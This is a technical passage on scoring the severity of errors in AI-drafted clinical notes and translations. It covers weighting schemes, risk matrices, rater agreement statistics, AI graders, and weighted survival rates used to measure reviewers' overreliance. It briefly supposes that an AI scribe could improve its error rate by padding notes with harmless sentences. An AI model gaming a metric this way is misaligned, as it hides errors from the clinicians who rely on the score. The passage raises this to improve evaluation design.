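| 1, 2, 3 | 184 | 392 | 2.1 |
| 1, 5, 10 | 318 | 965 | 3.0 |
| 1, 5, 25 | 393 | 1,820 | 4.6 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 933 | 6,385 | 6.8 |

The recipes come out worse under every weighting tried, so that conclusion doesn't depend on a particular choice of weights. But the same errors can make them look twice as bad or nearly five times as bad, depending on the weights, so any claim about the size of a difference needs to state the weights used.

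### Sums, worst errors, pass marks and rates

After choosing weights, a grader still has to combine them into a verdict on a document. The four usual methods treat the same errors very differently.

A *sum* adds up the weights of all remaining errors. Removing any error improves the score, which makes a sum useful for comparing reviewers, but fixing many small errors can make up for leaving a large one. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, a reviewer who removes 26 misspellings and leaves an overdose scores better than one who does the reverse.

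The *maximum* counts only the worst error in the document. Fixing minor errors therefore can't hide an overdose, but a note with one overdose scores the same as a note with six, and a reviewer who catches five of the six gets no credit.

A *rate* divides the sum of penalty points by the length of the text. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation* that without this step, a passage with two major errors scores −10 and the same passage printed twice scores −20, though its quality hasn't changed. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports penalty points per 100 words of translation, and *LQM* subtracts the points per 100 words from a perfect score of 100, with a floor at zero.

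An AI scribe can improve its error rate by padding the note with harmless sentences, because the points for an overdose are then divided by more words. The rate also depends on how notes are pooled. Suppose a 100-word note has one major error, worth 5 points, and a 900-word note has none. Averaging the two notes' rates gives 2.5 points per 100 words, while dividing total points by total words gives 0.5. People also don't seem to judge by rates. In the experiment by Kocmi and colleagues, raters' overall scores correlated more strongly with the number of major errors in a segment (−0.52) than with the number of major errors per word (−0.37).

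The MQM Council, which maintains the framework, has moved away from a single formula. In 2024, Lommel and colleagues presented a calibrated linear model and a non-linear one as additions to the original raw score.

A *threshold* turns a score into pass or fail. Zainaldin and colleagues called 95 or more a high pass, 87 to 95 a low pass and anything lower a fail. They chose these cut-offs based on how the scores were distributed and what they meant for a reader's understanding. They then tried a second rule that failed any passage with a critical error, whatever its score. On the drug recipes, this lowered the pass rate from 63.3% to 43.3%, because six of the 30 translations had passing scores despite containing a critical error.

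A translation with a critical error can still pass if it is long enough, because the penalty is divided by the word count. In a 300-word translation, one critical error deducts 25 ÷ 300 × 100 = 8.3 points, leaving a score of 91.7, a low pass. In a 500-word translation, the same error deducts 5 points, leaving 95, a high pass.

The invented clinic note shows how much the rules can differ. Reviewer A left five functional errors and a tenfold overdose, while Reviewer B left fourteen misspellings and similar errors. The weights below are 1, 5 and 25, and the pass marks come from Zainaldin and colleagues.

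| Rule | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50 points | 14 points |
| Worst error | Harmful (25) | Cosmetic (1) |
| Rate, if the note has 500 words | 90.0, low pass | 97.2, high pass |
| Rate, if the note has 1,000 words | 95.0, high pass | 98.6, high pass |
| Any harmful error fails | Fail | Pass |

A 1,000-word note containing the overdose gets the top grade. Only the last rule fully prevents this, but it doesn't count errors below the harmful level, and A scores no better under it than a reviewer who never opened the draft.

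Zainaldin and colleagues suggest choosing the rule based on who will read the translation. The strict rule suits people who can't check the translation against the Greek, and the score alone may serve experts who can spot and repair an isolated critical error. Most people who read a signed note can't check it either, since they don't have the recording. For accepted outputs, it makes sense to report whether any harmful error got through and, separately, the weighted sum of the other errors.

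### Multiplying severity by likelihood

Many organisations rank risks by multiplying a severity grade by a likelihood grade. A *risk matrix* is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other, often with five levels of each, and a score or colour in every cell. An error of severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5, below an error of severity 2 and likelihood 3, which scores 6.

The idea comes from a sound calculation, in which a 10% chance of losing £1,000 has an expected cost of £100. That product is meaningful because both numbers have units, which grades lack. If we relabel the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps their order, the first error above scores 16 and the second still scores 6, so the ranking reverses.

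Even well-defined levels can mislead. Suppose a hospital sets likelihood level 2 at 20% to 40%, severity level 4 at 60 to 80 days of illness, and severity level 5 at 80 to 100 days.

| | Chance of harm | Illness if harm occurs | Matrix score | Expected illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error | 21% | 81 days | 2 × 5 = 10 | 17 days |
| Second error | 39% | 79 days | 2 × 4 = 8 | 31 days |

The matrix ranks the first error above the second, although the second causes nearly twice as much illness on average. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made this objection in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also found that when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Errors in AI drafts probably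 follow that pattern, with many misspellings and few overdoses.

In *failure mode and effects analysis*, a method for listing the ways a product or process could go wrong, engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ratings to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000. Only 120 different numbers are possible, and very different failures often get the same one. A failure rated 10 for severity and 2 for each of the others gets 40, and so does a failure rated 2 for severity, 5 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection.

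The two wrong doses of paracetamol show how this affects a severity scale. The half dose, which is harder to notice, might rate 4 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection. The double dose might rate 9, 3 and 3. The products are 96 and 81, so the half dose takes priority over the double dose, which can destroy a liver. An engineer deciding where to add a check might accept that order, but it is plainly wrong as a measure of what a reviewer let through. In 2019 the car industry, a heavy user of the method, replaced the product in its joint American and German handbook with a lookup table that puts severity first.

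Anyone who needs both severity and likelihood can keep them in separate columns and multiply them only when there are real estimates of both. The severity column is enough for judging a reviewer.

### Weights from costs and from comparisons

An organisation can give its weights a meaning by estimating how much an error at each level harms the people who run into it, in a unit such as time lost, and dividing by the figure for the mildest level. Suppose a cosmetic error wastes ten seconds of later readers' time and a missing referral date leads to a ten-minute phone call. The ratio is 1 to 60, much wider than 1 to 5. If a tenfold overdose has a one-in-twenty chance of reaching the patient and would then take up 40 hours of staff time, it takes up two hours on average, for a weight of 720.

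The calculation involves two choices that you can't see in a bare "25". The first is to count only staff time. Including a patient's suffering would mean giving it a value, which people will dispute. The second is to credit the physician with the pharmacist's check. Assuming that somebody acts on the error removes that credit and makes the weight 14,400. For untidy code, SonarQube's repair times can serve as the measure of harm.

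The other way to set weights is to fit them to expert judgement. Kocmi and colleagues asked translators and other bilingual speakers to mark minor and major errors in English–German translations and then give each segment an overall score from 0 to 100. They kept the minor weight at 1 and tried a range of major weights. The totals best matched the raters' scores with a major weight of 4.8, very close to the 5 that Freitag and colleagues had reached by a different method.

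That is some evidence that raters feel a major error is about five times as bad as a minor one, but it is little evidence about harm. The raters were scoring how much meaning and grammar the translation preserved, and the scale had no critical level. A different scheme, the evenly spaced weights of Sai and colleagues, also agreed with its annotators' overall scores, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in all five languages. Some agreement was bound to follow, since the annotators had just marked the errors. Kocmi and colleagues also found that the raters' overall scores ranked the translation systems more accurately than totals from the marked errors did, so adding up weights may miss something that a person notices when reading the whole passage.

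Experts could judge harm by comparing pairs of notes instead of scoring each one. A hospital would show clinicians two signed notes with different surviving errors and ask which one they would less like a colleague to act on. If *S* is the weighted total for a note, a simple model puts the chance that a clinician picks note 1 as the worse at 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*S*₁ − *S*₂)). The chance is a half when the totals are equal and approaches 1 as *S*₁ rises above *S*₂. Software then finds the weights that best reproduce the clinicians' choices. Dividing every weight by the weight for cosmetic errors sets that weight to 1 and expresses the others as multiples of it.

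The clinicians may always judge the note with the overdose to be worse, however many misspellings the other note contains. The fitted weight for a harmful error then grows without limit. The best interpretation is that they think no number of misspellings is as bad as one harmful error, and the right rule is to fail any note with a harmful error.

### Publishing the counts and a range of weights

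No single set of weights is clearly the right one, so the most useful thing a team can publish is the number of errors at each severity level, in both the draft and the accepted output, along with the definitions of the levels. Readers with other priorities can then apply their own weights, as they can with the UC Davis table but not with only a score of 3.8 out of 4.

The team can then show the two physicians' weighted survival rates under several sets of weights, from one that counts every error equally to one that counts severe errors much more heavily than minor ones.

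| Weights for cosmetic, functional, harmful | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 48% | 52% |
| 1, 5, 10 | 71% | 29% |
| 1, 3, 30 | 76% | 24% |
| 1, 5, 25 | 78% | 22% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 91% | 9% |

It also helps to state the weights at which the ranking flips. If a cosmetic error has a weight of 1, A scores worse than B whenever five times the functional weight plus the harmful weight exceeds 14. Anyone who thinks a functional error is at least three times as bad as a cosmetic one must therefore rank A below B, whatever weight they give an overdose.

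When the ranking changes within the range of weights, as it did for omissions and hallucinations, the team should report that it depends on the weights and not choose a single ranking. Using the middle of the range would hide the disagreement.

Teams should fix their main set of weights before they see the results, because a manager who knows which set favours which department can choose the outcome. They should also keep the same weights from year to year, or recalculate earlier scores when they change them. Steep weights make grading disputes affect the score more. If two raters disagree over whether one error is minor or critical, weights of 1, 5 and 25 make their scores differ by 24 points, which is more than the total for all the errors Reviewer B left in the note.

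## How far raters agree on severity

A hospital that wants to judge reviewers by a weighted score needs to know how often its raters disagree, and what they disagree about.

### Whether an error exists, what type it is and how severe it is

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, measured how far raters agreed on the type, subject and clinical significance of errors. Two annotators, a computational linguist and a medical student, independently compared dictated notes with a careful transcription of the recordings and gave each error a general type, such as a deleted word, and a subject, such as medication. Two practising physicians then judged separately which errors were *clinically significant*, meaning that they could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's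 care.

| Question | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an error? | Two annotators, 33 notes | Both marked 171 of the 329 errors that either one marked (52%) |
| What type is it? | The same two annotators | Same type and subject for 71.9% of the 171 |
| Is it clinically significant? | Two physicians | 85.7% |

The annotators could agree on the type of an error only if both had found it. Of all 329 errors, there were about 123 (37%) that both found and classified the same way. The physicians judged errors that other people had already found, so their 85.7% doesn't measure how many errors they would have found themselves.

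Zhou and colleagues also report that each annotator missed 21.7% of the other's errors on average, which is hard to reconcile with their error counts. If the two marked similar numbers of errors, each marked about 250 and missed 79 of the other's, or 32%. Most of the errors found by only one annotator were minor changes to ordinary English words, but 32 of the 158 involved clinical information. An error a rater misses gets zero weight in that rater's score, however severe it is.

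### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

*Percent agreement* is the share of items that two raters grade the same way. It is easy to understand, but two people who guess will also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance.

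The table below comes from Fox and colleagues' study of whether AI checkers notice omissions. Two AI models graded facts from consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral, and the team kept the lower grade when the models differed. A physician on the team then graded 20 of the facts without seeing the AI grades.

| AI grade | Physician: critical | Physician: supporting | Physician: peripheral | Total |
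|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Supporting | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Peripheral | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 5 | 20 |

They agreed on 3 + 6 + 5 = 14 facts, or 70%. Chance agreement is how often they would be expected to agree if each side had assigned the same number of each grade at random. Both would have chosen "critical" for 7/20 × 4/20 = 7% of the facts, "supporting" for 19.25% and "peripheral" for 7.5%, a total of 33.75%. Kappa is therefore (70 − 33.75) ÷ (100 − 33.75) = 0.55.

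Plain kappa counts a disagreement between critical and supporting the same as one between critical and peripheral. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit when the two grades are close. With half credit for grades one level apart, observed agreement is 85%, chance agreement is 59.5% and kappa rises to 0.63.

Giving partial credit means choosing weights. If peripheral, supporting and critical errors weigh 1, 5 and 25 points, each disagreement can count as the difference in points between the two ratings. The AI and the physician then differ by an average of 5.2 points per fact, compared with 9.8 expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 5.2 ÷ 9.8 = 0.47. Kappa falls because five of the six disagreements were about whether a fact was critical, which these weights count most heavily. This version of kappa is the most relevant for a team that plans to use those weights.

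*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing grades, and it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. On this table, with all disagreements counted equally, it is also 0.55.

With only 20 facts, none of these figures is precise. The 95% interval for the weighted kappa of 0.63 runs from 0.32 to 0.86.

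### Why kappa falls when severe errors are rare

In this invented example, two raters decide whether each of 100 errors is harmful. They disagree on 10 errors in both columns.

| | Harmful errors common | Harmful errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 45 | 2 |
| Only rater 1 says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater 2 says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Both say not harmful | 45 | 88 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
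| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

When nearly every error is harmless, two raters who say "harmless" almost every time will often agree by chance, so their agreement adds little to kappa. In the right-hand column, the raters agreed on only 2 of the 12 errors that at least one of them called harmful. The low kappa can look unfair because they rightly agreed on 88 harmless errors, but the 90% agreement hides a serious problem for a scale meant to catch harmful errors.

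In the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, two AI models checked 5,898 candidate errors and gave the same verdict on 86.2% of them, mostly because both rejected the great majority. The published counts imply a kappa of about 0.44. At least one model accepted 1,235 of the candidates, and both accepted only 423 of those, or 34%.

The 85.7% agreement on clinical significance is hard to interpret for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues give no kappa, and only about 6% of the errors in the raw transcripts were classed as significant. If two physicians each flagged 6 errors in 100 and never flagged the same one, they would still agree on the other 88. If the 85.7% covered all errors, it would be lower than that 88%. But Zhou and colleagues define it as the "percentage overlap" between the physicians' classifications, so it may cover only errors that at least one physician flagged, which would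 make it impressive. The four counts in a table like the one above would settle the question.

A team can oversample severe errors so that it has enough of them to test, but the kappa from that sample won't be comparable with one from an ordinary sample.

### Agreement that an error exists

Psychiatrists disagreed about what counted as an error even when the text was short and they had the original next to it. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote 63 psychiatric notes in language suitable for patients, and three researchers independently looked for errors in a subset. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.64, slightly below the commonly recommended minimum of 0.67.

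One error shows why this is hard. The model turned "No suicidality" into a statement that the patient expressed no suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists counted this as an error because suicidality also covers intentions and behaviour, but another reader might accept it as a plain-language version. The three raters had developed the instructions for the AI together, so reviewers who had never met would probably agree less.

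Translation has similar problems. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, first asked six experts to choose the better of two translations for 40 texts. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 50%, the level expected by chance, to 82.5%. The team then hired two annotators for each of eight translation tasks to mark errors with the MQM framework, using 13 categories and two severity levels.

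| | Kappa by segment | Alpha by marked passage |
|---|---|---|
| English–German contest data, 2020 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| English–German contest data, 2021 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Yan and colleagues, lowest of eight tasks | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Yan and colleagues, average of eight tasks | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Yan and colleagues, highest of eight tasks | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The averages here cover only the eight tasks, while the published averages, 0.321 and 0.555, also include the two older contest datasets. None of these figures measures agreement on severity alone. Annotators may disagree because one missed an error, or because they marked different words or chose different categories, so the low kappas don't show that annotators can't tell minor errors from major ones.

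### Grades on the medication error index

The best-tested severity scale here is the NCC MERP index. Results differ widely between studies, apparently because of what the raters had to grade.

*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) describes a survey of 27 written scenarios sent to hospital staff who used a national error-reporting system. The 101 people who completed it reached a kappa of 0.61, which the paper describes as substantial agreement.

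*Reliability of the assessment of preventable adverse drug events* (2008) used 30 potential medication errors involving real hospital patients. Five pharmacists and five physicians judged whether each error had caused the patient's problem and how severe the consequences were. Their kappa for severity was only 0.25. The study suggests that a real patient's situation is hard to assess, while a written scenario can state the facts that matter. A grader reading a signed note is in a position closer to that of these raters, and often has to predict the consequences too.

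In a third study, *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three experts graded 118 errors in prescriptions for intravenous feeding. At least two chose the same severity category for 85 errors (72%), but all three agreed on only 23 (20%). A few missing grades account for some of the gap between these figures. The 23 unanimous grades were all in category C, for errors that reached the patient and did no harm, so the experts never agreed unanimously that an error had caused harm.

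A rater can also disagree with their own earlier grade. Williams and Ashcroft (2009) tested the NHS severity scale for this in *Medication errors* by giving 40 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and pharmacy technicians the same nine scenarios on two occasions.

Software scales that break severity into smaller questions make disagreements easier to locate. Two analysts who score the database flaw described earlier with CVSS might differ only on whether an attacker needs an ordinary login. One would score it 9.8 (critical) and the other 8.8 (high), and they could settle the difference by looking at the login page. If they had written only "critical" and "high", they would first have to work out what they disagreed about.

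### The same rubric in different hands

In the 2026 scribe research, clinicians checked the AI's severity grades four times, using the same written rubric each time and without seeing the AI grades beforehand.

| Grader | What they graded | Same grade as the AI | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician on the team | 20 facts from the omission study | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Same physician | 24 facts, chosen to include many AI "critical" grades | 9 | 14 | 1 |
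| Same physician | 20 errors in scribe notes | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Independent clinician | 12 other errors in scribe notes | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The AI graded some errors as more severe than the clinicians did and others as less severe. In the first check, the physician kept 3 of the AI's 7 critical grades and lowered the other four to supporting. When the same physician graded errors from the scribe audit, all four disagreements were over errors that the AI had marked supporting and the physician graded critical. The independent clinician then graded three errors lower than the AI did.

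Fox and colleagues conclude that the rubric has not been shown to lean in either direction, and the samples are too small and too different to support a stronger conclusion. The two clinicians never graded the same errors, so kappa cannot be calculated between them. The physician also wrote the rubric, which probably raised agreement.

The second check had the most disagreement. The physician graded all 24 facts in under eight minutes and agreed with only 3 of the AI's 15 "critical" grades. Later that day, after seeing the AI's grades and reasons, the physician changed five more to critical. One was a patient's cough, first graded peripheral, which can indicate a blood clot in the lung when combined with the patient's calf symptoms.

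Fox and colleagues attribute the changes to context missed in a fast reading. That is plausible for the cough, but the AI's reasons may also have swayed the physician, and the study's design can't separate these explanations. Even after the changes, only 8 of the 15 grades matched.

### How weights magnify disagreement

Of the 20 facts in the first check, the AI graded 7 as critical, 7 as supporting and 6 as peripheral, while the physician graded 4 as critical, 11 as supporting and 5 as peripheral. Whether that difference matters depends on the weight given to each grade.

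| Weights for peripheral, supporting, critical | AI total | Physician total | AI total is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 41 | 39 | 5% |
| 1, 5, 10 | 111 | 100 | 11% |
| 1, 5, 25 | 216 | 160 | 35% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 776 | 515 | 51% |

The grades are the same in every row. Moving a fact between critical and supporting changes the total by 1 point with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and by 20 points with weights of 1, 5 and 25.

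The totals also understate the disagreement, because a grade that went up partly cancels one that went down. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the six disagreements add up to 104 points, but the totals differ by only 56. This cancelling helps if a hospital wants the average over thousands of notes, but it can't be relied on for a single note or one physician's review.

The effect is larger in the second check. With the same weights, the AI's grades for the 24 facts total 404 points. The physician's original grades total 156 and the revised grades total 260, an increase of two thirds in a day. The sample deliberately included many facts the AI had called critical, so the increase would be smaller in an ordinary set of notes.

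Before choosing its weights, a team should therefore check how well its raters agree, especially on which errors belong in the heaviest level. If they often disagree there, scores on a steep scale depend mostly on who did the grading.

### Merging levels

Using fewer severity levels is the simplest way to improve agreement. In the 2007 study, kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.74 when the nine NCC MERP categories were merged into six, although the 95% intervals (0.41 to 0.81 and 0.56 to 0.90) overlap. In the 2008 study, reducing the index to a yes-or-no question about harm raised the ten raters' kappa from 0.25 to 0.36.

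Which levels are merged matters more than how many remain. These figures come from merging levels in the table of 20 facts:

| Scale | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, supporting, peripheral | 70% | 0.55 |
| Critical or not | 75% | 0.39 |
| Peripheral or not | 95% | 0.88 |

The AI and the physician agreed almost perfectly on which facts hardly mattered, but disagreed about which were critical. Merging the two lower levels keeps that disagreement and removes much of the agreement. Merging critical with supporting gives excellent agreement, but an overdose would then get the same severity rating as a missing explanation.

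Merging two severity levels is sensible where raters can't tell them apart and the difference wouldn't change any decision. Merging can't settle disagreement in a hospital about which errors might kill someone.

### Definitions, training and time

Rubrics with written definitions and examples seem to improve agreement a great deal, but the evidence is limited. Fox and colleagues found a kappa of 0.18, hardly better than chance, when two AI models graded the severity of the same facts without a rubric. With a rubric, kappa was 0.66, but the models and the facts were also different, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. Both models that used the rubric also graded more severely with it than without it, so a rubric can shift grades as well as align them.

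The physician kept a normal pulse examination at "supporting" but called it "very borderline", explaining that "if the pulses were absent i think it would be critical". A rubric could include that pair as an example, with omitting the normal finding rated supporting and omitting the abnormal one rated critical. Examples near a boundary are more useful than obvious ones, which raters can grade without help.

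Step-by-step instructions don't necessarily improve agreement. The 2007 study randomly assigned people to use the NCC MERP index alone, with an algorithm on paper, or with one on a computer. Agreement did not differ among the groups. The algorithm may have repeated what the category descriptions already made clear.

Raters usually train by grading the same material, comparing their answers and discussing the differences. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a study of prescribing errors in children, pharmacists did this before collecting data. Their lowest kappa for severity was 0.76 at the start and 1.0 when they were retested a year later.

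These are the best severity figures here, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. It also used the most experienced pharmacist as the standard, and raters can learn to reproduce one person's judgement perfectly, including their mistakes.

Yan and colleagues gave the annotators who marked errors two rounds of practice and feedback. These annotators had an average kappa of 0.35, compared with 0.21 and 0.23 in the contest data. The texts and languages also differed, so training may not be the reason for the higher agreement.

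Raters also need enough time and the whole document. Fox and colleagues asked the physician whether ten omissions that the AI checkers had rejected were real errors. The physician couldn't answer for two of them, which the team blamed on its design, because most items showed only part of the note. For example, a rater can't tell whether an allergy is missing without seeing the rest of the note.

### Averaging several raters

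Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of any one rater's quirks. Dean and Barber's 1999 scale for medication errors uses the mean score of several judges. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of *k* raters as *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If kappa is used as a rough stand-in for *r*, the two NCC MERP studies imply very different numbers of raters. At a kappa of 0.61, as with the written scenarios, three raters bring the reliability of the average to about 0.82. At 0.25, as with the hospital patients, reaching 0.80 takes twelve raters, which is more clinicians than most hospitals could spare to grade errors in signed notes.

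The formula also assumes that the raters' differences are random. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the raters share, such as physicians' tendency to underrate a problem that pharmacists would notice.

Instead of averaging their grades, raters can discuss each error and agree on one. In the 2008 study, the five pharmacists agreed on a joint grade for each error, and so did the five physicians. The kappa between the two panels was 0.30, barely higher than the 0.25 among individuals. The study recommends mixed panels of pharmacists and physicians, which is reasonable, but it didn't test them. A mixed panel would at least make the two professions discuss their disagreements before anyone calculated a score.

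### AI graders

An AI grader can apply the same rubric to every error in thousands of notes, which no team of clinicians has time to do. The AI models in the omission study agreed with each other fairly well once they had a rubric, but that doesn't show their grades are right, because models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes.

In the first check, the physician agreed with 7 of the 12 grades that the two models had agreed on, and with 7 of the 8 where the models had differed and the lower grade stood. A difference this small could be chance, but the models' agreement was clearly not a reliable sign that a grade was correct.

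AI graders are most useful for a first pass, after which clinicians regrade all the errors near the top of the scale and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, clinicians could find errors the AI had graded too severely but not dangerous ones it had graded too low.

### Publishing the disagreement

Teams often settle disagreements between raters and publish only the final grades. The rule they use to settle disagreements can change the score as much as the choice of rater does. These totals use the 20 facts and weights of 1, 5 and 25.

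| Rule | Critical | Supporting | Peripheral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lower grade | 3 | 11 | 6 | 136 |
| Physician's grades | 4 | 11 | 5 | 160 |
| Average the two totals | – | – | – | 188 |
| AI's grades | 7 | 7 | 6 | 216 |
| Take the higher grade | 8 | 7 | 5 | 240 |

When raters disagree on severity, taking the lower grade avoids false alarms, while taking the higher one avoids dismissing a danger that one rater saw. Either rule can be right, but a team should choose one before grading and apply it to both the draft and the signed note.

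The team should also publish the range of scores, here 136 to 240. "Both raters called three errors critical, and only one rater called another five critical" is more informative than a score of 188. If a reviewer compares well with colleagues at both ends of the range, the raters' disagreement doesn't affect the verdict. If the reviewer's ranking changes from one end to the other, the team needs to look at the five disputed errors before it draws any conclusions about the reviewer.

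## Measuring overreliance with severity weights

A list of errors graded by severity describes the signed note. To judge the reviewer who signed it, an auditor also needs to know which errors were already in the AI draft and whether finding them would have been worth the reviewer's time.

### Counting the faulty drafts people accept

Experiments usually measure overreliance as the share of faulty AI outputs that people accept. In their writing study, Ghosh and colleagues had each participant review AI plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained one planted error. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for reorganising council minutes lacked a step it needed, and the plan for summarising a news article had irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any error. Participants wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified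 the error. Accepting a faulty draft counted as overreliance, and rejecting a sound one counted as underreliance.

This measure counts every miss equally. Someone who accepts only the news summary with the irrelevant steps has a rate of one in three, and so does someone who accepts only the minutes with the missing step. If an auditor gave the irrelevant steps a weight of 1 and the other two errors 5 each, the first person would have missed 1 of 11 points (9%) and the second 5 of 11 (45%). Ghosh and colleagues tried to make the errors equally hard to spot but did not try to make them equally serious, and they make no claims about the impact of particular error types.

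The study compared prompts that make people think before they accept a draft. People who had to name an assumption behind the AI's plan accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who had to imagine a step changing accepted the most. That was the only significant difference in overreliance between groups. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, ranked the groups' accuracy in the opposite order. That analysis may have counted wrong answers instead of right ones, but the paper includes no such explanation, so the ranking of the prompts is doubtful until someone resolves the discrepancy.

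### The weighted survival rate

The severity-weighted survival rate, already used to compare the two invented reviewers, counts misses by weight:

severity-weighted survival rate = total weight of surviving draft errors ÷ total weight of all draft errors

Suppose a draft has eight cosmetic errors, one functional error and one harmful error, with weights of 1, 5 and 25. The errors total 8 + 5 + 25 = 38 points. The reviewer corrects the harmful error and three cosmetic ones, leaving five cosmetic errors and the functional one. These total 5 + 5 = 10 points, so the rate is 10/38, or 26%.

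While making these corrections, the reviewer also mistypes a dose that the AI had got right, which introduces a harmful error worth 25 points. The survival rate excludes this error, which is counted in a separate figure with the same denominator, 25 ÷ 38 = 66%. Adding the two gives 92%, the total error weight in the signed note as a share of the draft's. The 92% is the relevant figure for patient safety, while the 26% survival rate measures reliance on the AI. Unlike the survival rate, the combined figure can exceed 100%.

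To calculate the rate for a reviewer's whole workload, the auditor should add up the points across all drafts before dividing. A draft whose only error is an uncorrected misspelling has a rate of 100%, and so does a draft whose only error is an uncorrected overdose, so averaging the drafts' rates would count the two equally. A draft without errors has no rate, because its denominator is zero.

A reviewer who signs everything unread scores 100% no matter how good the AI is. The rate measures how well reviewers check the drafts, but the danger to patients also depends on how many severity points the drafts contained.

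### Two reviews of 217 dictated notes

Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned the recordings into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The team graded the errors that remained after each review. The software made 7.4 errors per 100 words, which is a poor guide to the accuracy of tools made a decade later. The study is still useful because the team compared all three versions with its own careful transcription of the recording.

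| | All errors | Clinically significant | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 8,161 | 468 | 7,693 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 420 |
| After the physician signed | 328 | 21 | 307 |
| Removed by transcriptionists | 94.4% | 91.2% | 94.5% |
| Removed by physicians | 28.9% | 48.8% | 26.9% |

Transcriptionists removed a slightly smaller share of the significant errors than of the other errors, while physicians removed a much larger share of the significant ones. If a significant error has a weight of 25 and any other error a weight of 1, the errors physicians received had a total weight of 420 + 41 × 25 = 1,445. The errors they left had a weight of 307 + 21 × 25 = 832, or 58% of that total.

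| Weight of a significant error | Survival rate, transcriptionists | Survival rate, physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 71% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 66% |
| 25 | 7.5% | 58% |
| Significant errors only | 8.8% | 51% |

Weighting therefore makes the first review look slightly worse and the second much better. It doesn't show that either profession is more careful. The physicians received text that a professional had already corrected, so they faced the errors that person had missed. Half of them also took more than 23 hours to sign after getting the text back, and one note waited 146 days, so many were probably checking it against memory.

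Zhou and colleagues were counting notes, not errors, when they wrote that human review has a more pronounced effect on significant errors, which is why this seems to contradict the transcriptionists' figures. After the transcriptionists' review, the number of notes with any error fell by 38%, from 209 to 129, and the number with a significant error fell by 77%, from 138 to 32. The software's text had about 38 errors per note, and a note with one remaining error still counted as having an error even if the transcriptionist had fixed all the others. The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% that *For the record* reports is also in the share of notes with at least one significant error, not the share of errors.

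The physicians' rates in the table are upper limits. The team counted the errors in each version but did not track individual errors, so the 21 significant errors in the signed notes include any that physicians introduced. Physicians added information to 59 notes. If six of the 21 errors were new, only 15 of the original 41 survived, or 37%. Physicians also deleted information from 37 notes, which would have removed any errors in the deleted passages, whether or not anyone had noticed them. Some errors certainly survived both reviews. For example, one physician dictated a prescription for the opioid oxycodone every four hours *as needed*. The software omitted "as needed", and neither reviewer restored it.

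The sample is also small. The 41 significant errors came from only 32 notes, and even if the errors were independent of one another, the 95% interval for the physicians' 51% would run from about 36% to 66%. Splitting the errors by type of note weakens the result further.

| Type of note | All errors, before and after the physician | Survival rate | Significant errors, before and after | Survival rate | Rate with a weight of 25 |
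|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 195, 163 | 84% | 13, 6 | 46% | 61% |
| Office notes | 128, 53 | 41% | 17, 9 | 53% | 50% |
| Operative notes | 138, 112 | 81% | 11, 6 | 55% | 64% |

Weighting errors by severity makes the physicians who signed office notes look worse. They did far better than the physicians who signed the other notes on the plain count of errors, but the three groups are too close to tell apart on significant errors.

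One table in the paper gives 239 errors in office notes after the transcriptionists' review, and another gives 128. The 239 must be a mistake, because only 128 brings the total for the three types of note to the published 461. Using 239 would give a plain survival rate of 22% for office notes, about half the correct figure.

### When leaving an error is reasonable

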